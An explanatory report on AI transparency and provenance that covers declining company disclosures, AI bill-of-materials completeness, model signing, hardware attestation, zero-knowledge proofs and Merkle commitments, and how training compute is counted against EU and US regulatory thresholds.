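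The fall in the mean score from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also added four companies that averaged 21.5 points, and without them the mean would have been about 49. In *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), Exame therefore advised caution in interpreting the decline.

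Individual disclosures show clearer evidence of retreat. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. Those figures imply between 0.8 and 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour, so an outsider could at least judge whether they were plausible together. In 2025, AI21 Labs disclosed neither figure, though it was still among the top three companies.

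The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Among those that declined, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another thought this type of transparency unsuitable for a company that serves businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

The Index also shows how much work it takes to collect facts from prose. For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent search the public documents. The people missed relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the agent missed it on eight. The agent found little extra on training data and compute, where the answer was usually deep in a long technical report, and it missed up to eight such indicators per company. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check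 its results. The agent ran on a 2025 model, and newer ones would probably do better, but most of the search would have been unnecessary if the companies had published these numbers in fixed fields.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues covers 30 AI agents, which are products that can carry out tasks with some independence. It found that most of their developers also share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society.

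### How much of an AI SBOM a tool can fill

Most published models come from smaller developers, who upload them to Hugging Face with a model card of whatever length they like. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 32,000 of these cards. Developers were most likely to fill in the training section and least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

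Two years later, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how well software could turn such pages into declarations. The researchers started with records of 2.9 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. An OWASP tool read each model's public page, wrote a CycloneDX file, and scored the file's completeness out of 100 based on which fields contained an entry.

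The average score was 54.31, and no file scored above 68.7. The average overstates how well the files describe the models, because every file earned all 20 points available for fields that describe the declaration itself, such as the format's name and the file's serial number. The model-card fields, which carry the most weight, were on average less than a fifth complete.

| Field | Share of files with an entry |
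|---|---|
| Name, version, package URL | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, metrics | 0% |

The two rows on descriptions show that a high completeness score can mean little. Nearly every file has a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 contain more than a placeholder. If a regulator required a description but checked only that the field wasn't empty, nearly every file would pass.

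The zeros probably arose because the tool failed to find the relevant text or put it in a different field. Many model cards on Hugging Face have a section on intended use, so it's hard to believe that none of these popular models had one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The study therefore measures what this tool could obtain from public pages, which may be less than the pages contain and is certainly less than the developers know.

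Developers' documentation habits still affected what the files contained. Technical limitations appeared in 49% of the files for models whose developers linked to a research paper and named a dataset, compared with 7% for models whose developers did neither. The same tool wrote all the files, so better extraction alone wouldn't supply the missing information.

Tools for ordinary software also leave gaps, even after years of development. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three popular SBOM generators and found that they filled in names, versions and identifiers at least 99.7% of the time but never filled in the supplier. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested whether entries were correct and found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. The paper attributes many of the failures to missing or inconsistent information in the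 software projects.

By contrast, 99.99% of the Hugging Face files list a supplier, probably because every model's address on the platform contains the name of the account that uploaded it, so the tool can always find one. But the uploader may have only converted someone else's model to another file format. A field is easy to fill when the platform already stores something similar, but the stored value may not be quite what the field is meant to record.

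### Filling the fields from inside the company

A developer could fill in far more of a declaration than an outsider, because the training software already records many of the facts. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) built a generator that takes settings and test scores from MLflow, a program developers use to track training runs. For fields that need prose, a small language model reads the code and documentation and writes a summary.

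The tool's creators tried it on eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields it produced. They judged 59% perfect and another 32% good, with minor omissions. Settings and scores copied from the training records were consistently rated perfect. The written summaries were less reliable because the language model sometimes invented details or lost context in long files, and describing limitations often required knowledge that wasn't in any of the files. The sample is small, and the creators were rating their own tool. They rated only the fields it produced, so the combined 91% is not comparable with the 54 points in the Hugging Face study.

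This suggests that the example developer could fill in most of the top half of the declaration with little work. Its records would include the parameter count, the token count and the length of the training run, and a script could copy them into a file after each run.

The shop has a harder job because it doesn't have those records. A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had a similar problem when it tried to complete an AI bill of materials for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* that many items called for information that Meta had not published or that no one could verify, and that filling in the fields by hand was unsustainable at scale.

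Nathanson and colleagues recommend separate questions for developers and deployers, so that companies aren't asked for information they cannot know. They would also add a source, a link and a level of confidence to each answer, and accept "Undisclosed by publisher" as an entry. If the shop had to state training compute, it could then write that the developer had not disclosed it, instead of leaving a blank or copying an estimate from a news article. An auditor could count such entries by developer to see where information isn't being passed on.

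### Why fields stay empty

The simplest explanation for missing documentation is the effort it takes to write. This plausibly accounts for many of the models on Hugging Face, whose developers may be students or volunteers with nothing to gain from an hour of paperwork. It explains less well why a large company would leave out its training compute. A business that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run can easily report one number, which its engineers will have calculated before they started.

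For large developers, trade secrets are a better explanation. Competitors can tell from a model's size and the amount of training data how a company divided its computing budget. Withholding only one of the three figures may not keep it secret, because it can be calculated from the other two, so a company that wants to hide one has a reason to hide a second. If the example developer published 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, anyone could work out the 70 billion parameters.

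The risk of liability discourages developers from describing their data precisely. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over books. A developer that lists its datasets by name, rather than writing "publicly available text", may be giving rights holders the evidence for their next lawsuit. Disclosing known weaknesses carries a similar risk, since a customer who suffers harm could use the disclosure to show that the developer knew about the problem.

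Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information requested. For example, a company that trains on rented servers may depend on the cloud provider for its energy figures. The EU form allows "N/A" in this case, with a note on what is missing. Wan and colleagues give a company the point if it states that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. This is sensible because an auditor then knows whom to ask next.

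Many declarations also have no reader who would notice a blank entry. Business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, which may be why companies that sell mainly to them disclose more. Stanford CRFM found that the four such companies averaged about five times as many points on data, compute and other inputs as the other nine. Four companies are too few to confirm this explanation, and the secrets in their models may also be less valuable. The EU's rule that regulators receive documentation only on request gives providers less reason to fill in every entry, since a provider may go years before anyone asks for a particular one.

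### Confidential filing or publication

Developers have a reasonable case for giving sensitive facts to a regulator in confidence. Competitors could use published information to copy their work, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses or its operator's security could help an attacker. Developers may also give better answers in confidence. The EU form lets the AI Office obtain exact parameter and token counts, which many developers would refuse to publish. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the recipients to protect trade secrets and secure the information against theft.

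Publishing facts about a model lets more people check them. A regulator may lack the staff or the interest to examine a filing, but customers, journalists, academics and rival companies can all examine a published number, and some of them have a motive to find mistakes. A business that sells the model to its own customers also needs facts about it, which it can't get from an unpublished filing in Brussels. If the developer gave the AI Office one token count and an investor another, only someone with both documents could discover the difference.

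Past disclosures suggest that companies claim more secrecy than they need. When the Index team asked for reports in 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, including training compute in several cases. In 2025, IBM disclosed six things that no other company did. These examples suggest that some fields had been empty mainly because no one had asked. Disclosure may still harm a company, and one at the technical frontier probably has more to lose than IBM.

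The two approaches can work together if a schema specifies who can see each field. The example developer could file 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the regulator and publish a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, as the EU form already does for the parameter count. It could also publish a fingerprint of the confidential file, so that it couldn't replace the file later without detection. Customers could use the range to judge roughly what class of model they were buying, and the regulator could still test the exact figure.

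California's SB 53 lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A machine-readable declaration could take a similar approach to facts that a developer withholds entirely, by adding a reason from a fixed list to the "withheld" mark that CISA already asks for. Software could then find every developer that withholds its training compute as a trade secret, and an auditor with legal access could ask each of them for the number.

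## Tying a declaration to files and training runs

Even a complete declaration is only a set of statements about a model. The shop can declare 15 trillion tokens of training data, but nothing in its file connects that number to the 140 gigabytes of weights on its servers. Of the several ways to make the connection, the easiest shows which files a declaration describes, and the hardest would prove that a particular training run produced them.

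### Signing the model files

A hash in the declaration identifies the weights, but the reader has to trust whoever wrote the hash there. The developer can also sign the model itself, so that the shop and the auditor can each check where the files came from. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. To sign the example model, the developer's software would:

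1. compute a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens
2. list the files with their hashes in a manifest
3. sign the manifest with the developer's private key and store the signature in a separate file.

The shop's software then recomputes each hash, compares it with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity. The signature covers the whole manifest, so the check also fails if someone removes a file or changes the tokenizer, which a hash of the weights alone would not detect.

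Anyone can sign a file, so the person checking it has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* gives users of its Granite models a command that contains the IBM address they should look for. Without that address, a tampered copy with a stranger's valid signature could pass the check.

Anyone who stole a developer's private key could sign a tampered model in the developer's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a method that leaves no long-lived key to steal. The training software proves its identity, for example with a company account, and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. It then stores the certificate and the signature in a public log where entries can be added but not changed. If an insider signs an unauthorised model in the company's name, the company can find the entry, but only if someone monitors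 the log.

NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle platform has integrated the format too.

For the example model, a valid signature proves that the shop has exactly the files that the holder of the developer's key or account signed. The auditor still has to trust the developer to guard that account and the certificate issuer to check it. Hashing 140 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second takes a little over two minutes, and signing the manifest takes far less than a second. The signature doesn't verify the training data, though, and would still be valid if the developer had trained on half the declared data.

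### Signed records of each production step

The developer can also sign records of the work that produced the files. The software supply chain framework in-toto uses one record per step, with the hashes of the step's input and output files. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that a project's owner can specify in advance who should carry out each step and in what order, and software can then compare the records with that plan.

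SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a record of this kind should contain when someone builds a file. In simplified form, the record for converting the example model from 32 to 16 bits might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-70b",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c…e41b" } }
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "precision conversion",
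      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "example-70b-fp32",
          "digest": { "sha256": "41d7…0c9a" } },
        { "name": "conversion program",
          "digest": { "sha256": "c830…77f2" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example-lab cluster" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `subject` is the output, and `resolvedDependencies` lists the inputs. If the training run's record lists 41d7…0c9a as its output, software can join the two records and trace the shop's copy back to that run. The `pedigree` entry in the CycloneDX file made the same connection only by name.

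An auditor with both sets of weights could repeat the conversion, because rounding 70 billion numbers by the same rule gives the same result every time. Repeating the training would be impractical, because it would take thousands of chips several weeks, and small differences in the order in which the chips add numbers would probably lead to a different hash. The auditor therefore depends more on the record for the training than for the conversion.

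SLSA grades how well a record resists forgery. At the first level, a record has to exist. At the second, the service that runs the build signs the record, and at the third, that service also keeps the signing key out of reach of its users' code. Spoczynski and colleagues note that developers have begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning. The third level would stop one of the example developer's researchers from forging a record. It would do less to reassure an outside auditor, because the developer probably runs the training cluster itself and so controls the signing key.

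An auditor often starts from a list of requirements, and a pile of signed records doesn't show which of them meets which requirement. CycloneDX Attestations, a part of the format since version 1.6, makes this link. The entries for one requirement could look like this:

| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The developer keeps a record of all training data |
| Subject | example-70b, hash 9f2c…e41b |
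| Claim | The three listed datasets are the complete training data |
| Evidence | signed record of the training run |
| Counter-evidence | none |
| Conformance | 1.0 |
| Confidence | 0.8, because logs for the first week are missing |
| Signatory | the developer's head of compliance |

Software can use such a file to find requirements without a claim and claims without evidence, but it can't determine whether the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the training record shows which three datasets went into one run, but the word "complete" also implies that no earlier run used other data, and the file has no evidence of that. The signature proves only that the head of compliance was willing to make the claim, though it does give the auditor someone to question.

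### A platform that writes its own records

If the developer both trains the model and signs the records, the auditor has to trust the party under audit. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform built to act as a neutral observer. Developers upload a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes every input and output, writes an in-toto record and a CycloneDX file, and signs both with its own key. An auditor can later upload a model or dataset and have the platform compare its hash with the record.

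Vandendriessche and colleagues timed the production of the AI bill of materials on a machine with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor and an Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card. It took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That added 3% to a 13-second run and less than 0.2% to a run of almost four minutes.

The example model would need more time, mainly to hash the training data. At roughly four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which a single processor could hash in 17 hours at one gigabyte per second. Many processors could share the work, so hashing would add negligible time to weeks of training.

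If the example developer had used such a platform, the platform's operator would be vouching that these datasets, this starting model and these settings produced these weights. The auditor would have to trust the operator, its signing key and the container's isolation, since a user who escaped the container could falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues also point out that a poisoned dataset in the correct format would go undetected, because the platform doesn't check the quality of the data or the intent behind it.

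Developers of large models are unlikely to accept these conditions. The prototype handles only classification and regression in the TensorFlow framework, while large developers write their own training code and adjust it during a run. They would also have to hand their data and weights to the operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. This might help with trust, but developers still couldn't run their own code.

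### Attestation by hardware

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the auditor relies on a chip instead of a platform operator. The process has four steps:

1. The processor loads a program into a protected area of memory, which even the machine's operating system can't read or change, and computes the program's hash.
2. The program reads the data, does its work, and hashes the data and the result.
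3. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash and the program's output, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a program whose code the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, has examined.

The last step turns a signed hash into evidence about training. If the examined program produces a report only after training a model on the data it read, a valid report means the training took place.

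*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to produce entries for model cards and datasheets. One program trains a model and issues a statement that ties together the hashes of the weights, the architecture, the settings and the dataset. Other programs measure a model's accuracy or the proportion of men and women in a dataset. The auditor's software lists the kinds of claim each program may be used to certify, so a program approved for counting people in a dataset can't be used to certify a training run.

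Duddu and colleagues tested the system on a server with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y processor and 512 gigabytes of memory, using Intel's SGX technology for the protected area. The table shows the smallest and largest models they trained, and the one that took longest.

| Task | Parameters | Run without Laminator's steps | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 12,290 | 11 seconds | 0.035 seconds (0.32%) |
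| Classifying faces by age | 14.7 million | 644 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| Classifying film reviews | 2.0 million | 3,564 minutes | 0.12 seconds |

These percentages exclude the overhead of the TEE, because the comparison runs also used one. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a separate study in which this overhead was below 10% for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2. An ordinary processor is also far from handling a model the size of the example. In the test, it needed about two and a half days for a model with 2 million parameters, and the example model has 35,000 times as many. Large models are trained on graphics processors, and Nvidia's H100 does support TEEs, but Duddu and colleagues left this for later work.

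Attestation adds proportionally more time to a single answer than to training, because each hardware report takes about 30 milliseconds. A program can avoid most of this delay by attesting a signing key once and then using that key for every answer. Duddu and colleagues give a table that lists the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in that table imply 17% to 117%. The models tested took less than half a second per answer, so the percentage should be much lower for a large language model that takes several seconds.

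Spoczynski and colleagues' system, Atlas, joins the attestations for successive steps into a chain. Each attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so changing the record of how the developer cleaned the data would break every later link. Atlas uses Intel's TDX technology, which protects a whole virtual machine, and monitors the work as it proceeds. In preliminary tests, including fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, training took up to 8% longer, mostly because of the time spent writing the records. Laminator's overhead was much lower, partly because it keeps a less detailed record, hashing the inputs and outputs and signing once at the end. Atlas had trouble including graphics processors in its attestations, and neither project tested a run spread over thousands of chips.

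For the example model, hardware attestation would prove that a known program turned data with a stated hash into weights with a stated hash. The auditor would still have to trust the manufacturer and whoever examined the program. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from TEEs, sometimes including the keys that sign the reports. Intel and AMD have released updates for many of these flaws, but say their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access to a machine. This exclusion matters for audits because a developer that owns its chips has physical access to them and is the party the auditor wants to check.

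### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can tie weights to training data without relying on a chip maker. The example developer would publish hashes of its data and weights, then prove that it knows a dataset matching the first hash and that running the training program on that dataset produces weights matching the second. The auditor would learn nothing else about the data or the weights.

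To make such a proof, software translates the computation into a long list of equations built from additions and multiplications. The values in the developer's run satisfy all of these equations only if the run followed the program. The software then encodes the values as polynomials, so that checking the equations means testing whether two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a billion and the software compares the polynomials at one of about 2²⁵⁵ possible points, chosen at random, a false computation passes with a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁷. The software also adds random numbers to hide the data and weights.

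The auditor needs to trust only the mathematics, the proof software and the description of the training program. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the training it covers. Every layer of a neural network uses functions that aren't simple sums and products, and these are especially hard to translate into a form the proof software can handle.

Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Garg and colleagues on logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use. One pass through about 262,000 records with 1,024 values each took 72 seconds, including the proof. At about six operations per value, that is 1.6 billion operations, or about 22 million proved per second. The example's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about nine billion years at that rate. The comparison is crude, since newer methods are faster and many machines can share the work. But even a million machines,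 each working at the same rate, would need about 9,000 years.

Proofs of inference are much closer to being usable than proofs of training, because answering a question takes far less computation than training a model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports using graphics processors to prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Customers wouldn't wait that long for a reply, but an auditor could pick a few past replies and ask for proofs of those.

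### Commitments to secret records

The published hashes in a zero-knowledge proof are commitments, which a developer can also use without the proof. Suppose the example developer wants to keep its training record secret, while the auditor wants to be sure that nobody rewrites it after an accident. When training ends, the developer adds a long random number to the record, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. A year later, it gives the auditor the record and the random number. If they produce the same hash, the record hasn't changed, because nobody knows how to find two different records with the same hash.

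The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. If a competitor knew everything in a short record except the training compute, it could try 1.0 × 10²⁴, 1.1 × 10²⁴ and so on up to 9.9 × 10²⁴. One of these ninety guesses would give the published hash. If the record is hashed together with an unknown 256-bit random number, the competitor has no realistic chance of finding a match.

A developer that wants to reveal one entry without the rest can hash each entry separately, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains, which it publishes. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that an entry was among a million covered by the published hash, the developer reveals that entry and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The auditor combines them and checks that the result matches the published hash. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials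 (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a Merkle tree to tie the tables and predictions from a model to its bill of materials.

The auditor also needs to know when the developer published the hash, which a public log can show. According to Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, software can check a proof of inclusion to confirm that an entry is in Sigstore's log.

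A developer could easily get around a commitment by publishing hashes of two records, one with the true compute and one with a tenth of it, and later revealing whichever suited it better. To prevent this, a regulator could accept only one commitment per training run and require developers to publish it in a specified log under the model's name. The developer could still commit to a single false record on the first day, and the hash would show only that the record had not changed since.

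### Inputs that nobody recorded

Neither a signature nor a commitment makes a statement true. A trusted execution environment (TEE) attests to a computation as well as a statement, but it covers only what happens inside the environment.

For example, a TEE could confirm that the model trained on a file called "licensed books" with a particular hash, but not that the developer had a licence for any of the books. Duddu and colleagues leave facts like this to outside certifiers, who would examine a dataset and sign a statement about its hash. The TEE would then prove that the training used the certified dataset, and the certifier would still be responsible for checking the licences.

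Attestation also doesn't show that the examined program does what its writers intended. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a method of adding noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person. A report can confirm that the program for this method ran, but if it has a bug, the model may not have the intended privacy protection.

A more serious gap arises if the training doesn't start from scratch. The example developer could use 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP on an ordinary cluster, then load the resulting weights into a TEE and use the last 1.3 × 10²⁴ there. Every hash in the report would be correct, but the report would cover only about a fifth of the training computation. Similarly, if another model wrote part of the training text, the report would include the text's hash but not count the computation used to write the text.

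An auditor can close some of these gaps by requiring the chain to start from random weights generated inside the TEE and asking for a separate record for every dataset. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that Atlas can detect omitted dependencies because its log covers each operation. This works only for operations on machines that run Atlas, so something must still prevent the developer from working elsewhere. Every chain also eventually includes outside inputs, such as a web crawl or a contract with a publisher, and for these the auditor has to rely on a person or an organisation.

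### Passing trust from components to the whole system

An auditor of the shop's assistant could receive signed statements from a data supplier, the developer, a cloud company and the shop. The British project TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) tries to combine them. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues describe separate signed and versioned objects for datasets, code, weights, configuration and the deployed system. Each object contains hashes of the objects it came from, so software can trace the shop's assistant back to the web crawl.

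TechWorks (2024), the industry association behind the project, treats trust as transitive, which means that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. This is reasonable for file integrity. If the assistant contains the weights that the developer signed, and the developer's record correctly identifies the data, the auditor can connect the assistant to that data.

The rule works less well for other kinds of trust. The auditor may trust the developer to run a training program correctly, and the developer may trust a supplier to deliver a complete web crawl. It doesn't follow that the auditor should trust the supplier to have respected copyright. TechWorks itself calls trust subjective, and also writes it with added terms, one of them apparently for time. A usable rule would at least need to specify what each party trusts the other to do. The risk of a problem also grows with each link in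 the chain. If a chain has five independent links and each is 95% likely to be sound, the whole chain has only a 77% chance of being sound.

Known security flaws are the easiest property to pass from components to a system. TechWorks' *SBOM and TAIBOM* distinguishes between the "envelope", meaning every known flaw that the components could bring, and the "active" flaws, which an attacker could exploit in a particular deployment. If the shop's chat server has five known flaws and its model library has twelve, with two in common, the envelope contains fifteen. Software can calculate the envelope from the bill of materials, but finding the active flaws takes further analysis. Bias and safety can't be added up in this way. Even if a language model is accurately reported as harmless and a refund tool as reliable, the combined system could still pay out money to anyone who asks persuasively.

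Safronov and colleagues give no formal rules for combining statements about such properties, and they don't measure their system's overhead. They claim that TAIBOM helps detect poisoned training data, because a changed dataset no longer matches its signed hash. This check detects changes made after the dataset was signed, but not a harmful page that an attacker put on the web before the crawl.

For very large datasets, they suggest hashing only a sample of the data, which would save time but reliably catch only large changes. If the example's data consisted of a million blocks and the sample covered a random 1% of them, a change to a thousand blocks would almost certainly be caught, but a change to one block would have a 99% chance of being missed. Since hashing all the data takes less than a day, the time saved doesn't seem worth the missed changes.

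A TAIBOM statement can apply to one component or to a combination. According to TechWorks' *What's in the box?* (2024), whoever makes the statement identifies everything it depends on, such as a set of weights and the code that runs them. A statement about the example weights alone would apply to the shop, the hospital and the software firm, while a test result for the weights with the shop's code would apply only to systems that use both. TechWorks also expects readers to trust an independent test laboratory more than a company describing its own service, so two auditors with the same file could reach different conclusions about the assistant.

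Statements can also become wrong after someone has signed them. If researchers found poisoned pages in the web crawl, the hash links would let software find every model trained on the crawl and every system that uses those models. But the supplier's statement that the crawl was clean would still have a valid signature. Safronov and colleagues recognise that TAIBOM needs a way to revoke such statements, but leave it to future work. Until it has one, the shop's auditor would have to learn about the poisoned pages from another source.

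## Counting training compute

A signed record can tie the example model to its data and code, but the developer still has to calculate the value for the training FLOP field, which depends on what computation counts. Under EU rules, the example model's total could be 6.3 × 10²⁴ or 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would have extra legal duties at the higher figure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the rules for counting training compute. They don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers may use any reasonably accurate method, and the Commission describes two, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware.

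### Six operations per parameter per token

The architecture method multiplies the number of parameters *P* by the number of training tokens *D* and by six:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The six is the number of operations a chip performs per weight for each training token. In the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, the chip multiplies the weight by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, for a total of 2 FLOP.

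In the backward pass, the chip works out how to change the weights to improve the prediction. This takes two calculations for each weight:

- To find how the weight itself should change, the chip multiplies the error at the layer's output by the weight's input and adds the product to a total for the whole batch of text (2 FLOP).
- To pass the error back to the previous layer, it multiplies the error by the weight and adds the product to another sum (2 FLOP).

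The forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, and the backward pass takes 4. Updating the weights adds almost nothing, because it happens only once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens. For the example model, the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The omitted part grows with passage length. The Commission considers it negligible if the parameter count is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage, but every modern language model meets that condition, even for passages of 131,072 tokens, where the threshold is only about 11,000 parameters.

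The Commission probably meant the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the guidelines cite, states the condition in terms of width. If the example model has a width of 8,192 and trains on passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 8% to the total. With passages of 131,072 tokens, it would add 133%. Developers often use such long passages only for a short stage late in training, so attention usually adds much less than that to the total.

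Each token passes through only some of a sparse model's weights, so the compute formula should count only those active parameters. An estimate in the LessWrong discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts DeepSeek-R1's training compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 15 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters. Using all 671 billion of the model's parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A declaration should therefore state both the active and total parameter counts.

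### Chips, time, speed and utilisation

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips *N*, the time in seconds *L*, each chip's peak speed *H* and the average utilisation *U*, which is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Suppose the developer trained the example model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so they need about a million seconds, or 11.5 days, to reach 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 4,000 chips, the same total would take 46 days.

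Chip counts and times are usually easy to find in a developer's records, but utilisation is harder to establish. In one worked example, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a language model that used 370,000 hours of H100 time, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40%, the result would be 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A declaration should state whether the developer measured or assumed the utilisation.

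The peak speed depends on the numerical precision. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally at any precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed in the formula would report only about half the true figure.

The hardware method can also overcount. To save memory, training software often discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which would raise the example's total to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission excludes this repeated work, so a developer that starts from chip logs has to subtract it.

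### The 30% allowance

The estimate has to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 6.3 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be between 4.4 × 10²⁴ and 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is still below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But a developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ could have used 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. An auditor looking for models near the threshold should therefore include those with reported figures well below it.

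The two methods can differ by more than the allowance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, compared both estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the example's chip logs gave 8.8 × 10²⁴, the geometric mean would be about 7.5 × 10²⁴.

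For an audit, the two separate figures are more useful than a single agreed one, because a large gap between them might come from repeated work, a failed run or a stage of training that the developer forgot to count. A single figure is convenient for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold.

### The thresholds in the EU and the US

Under one of the EU's two compute thresholds, the European Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of the small models it had based the draft figure on were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had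 trained them only for research.

A FLOP threshold doesn't necessarily sort models by size. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so it falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission also allows exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

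The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can contest the classification but must show that the model isn't among the most advanced.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training compute threshold or learning that it will. The notification can be due before training starts, because companies plan large runs in advance. In it, the provider should give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

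The main US threshold is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and counts both integer and floating-point operations, including those from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

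### Synthetic text from a larger model

Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion of the example's 15 trillion training tokens. Writing text needs only the forward pass, so the formula uses 2 instead of 6, which gives 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding this to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training gives 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's higher threshold.

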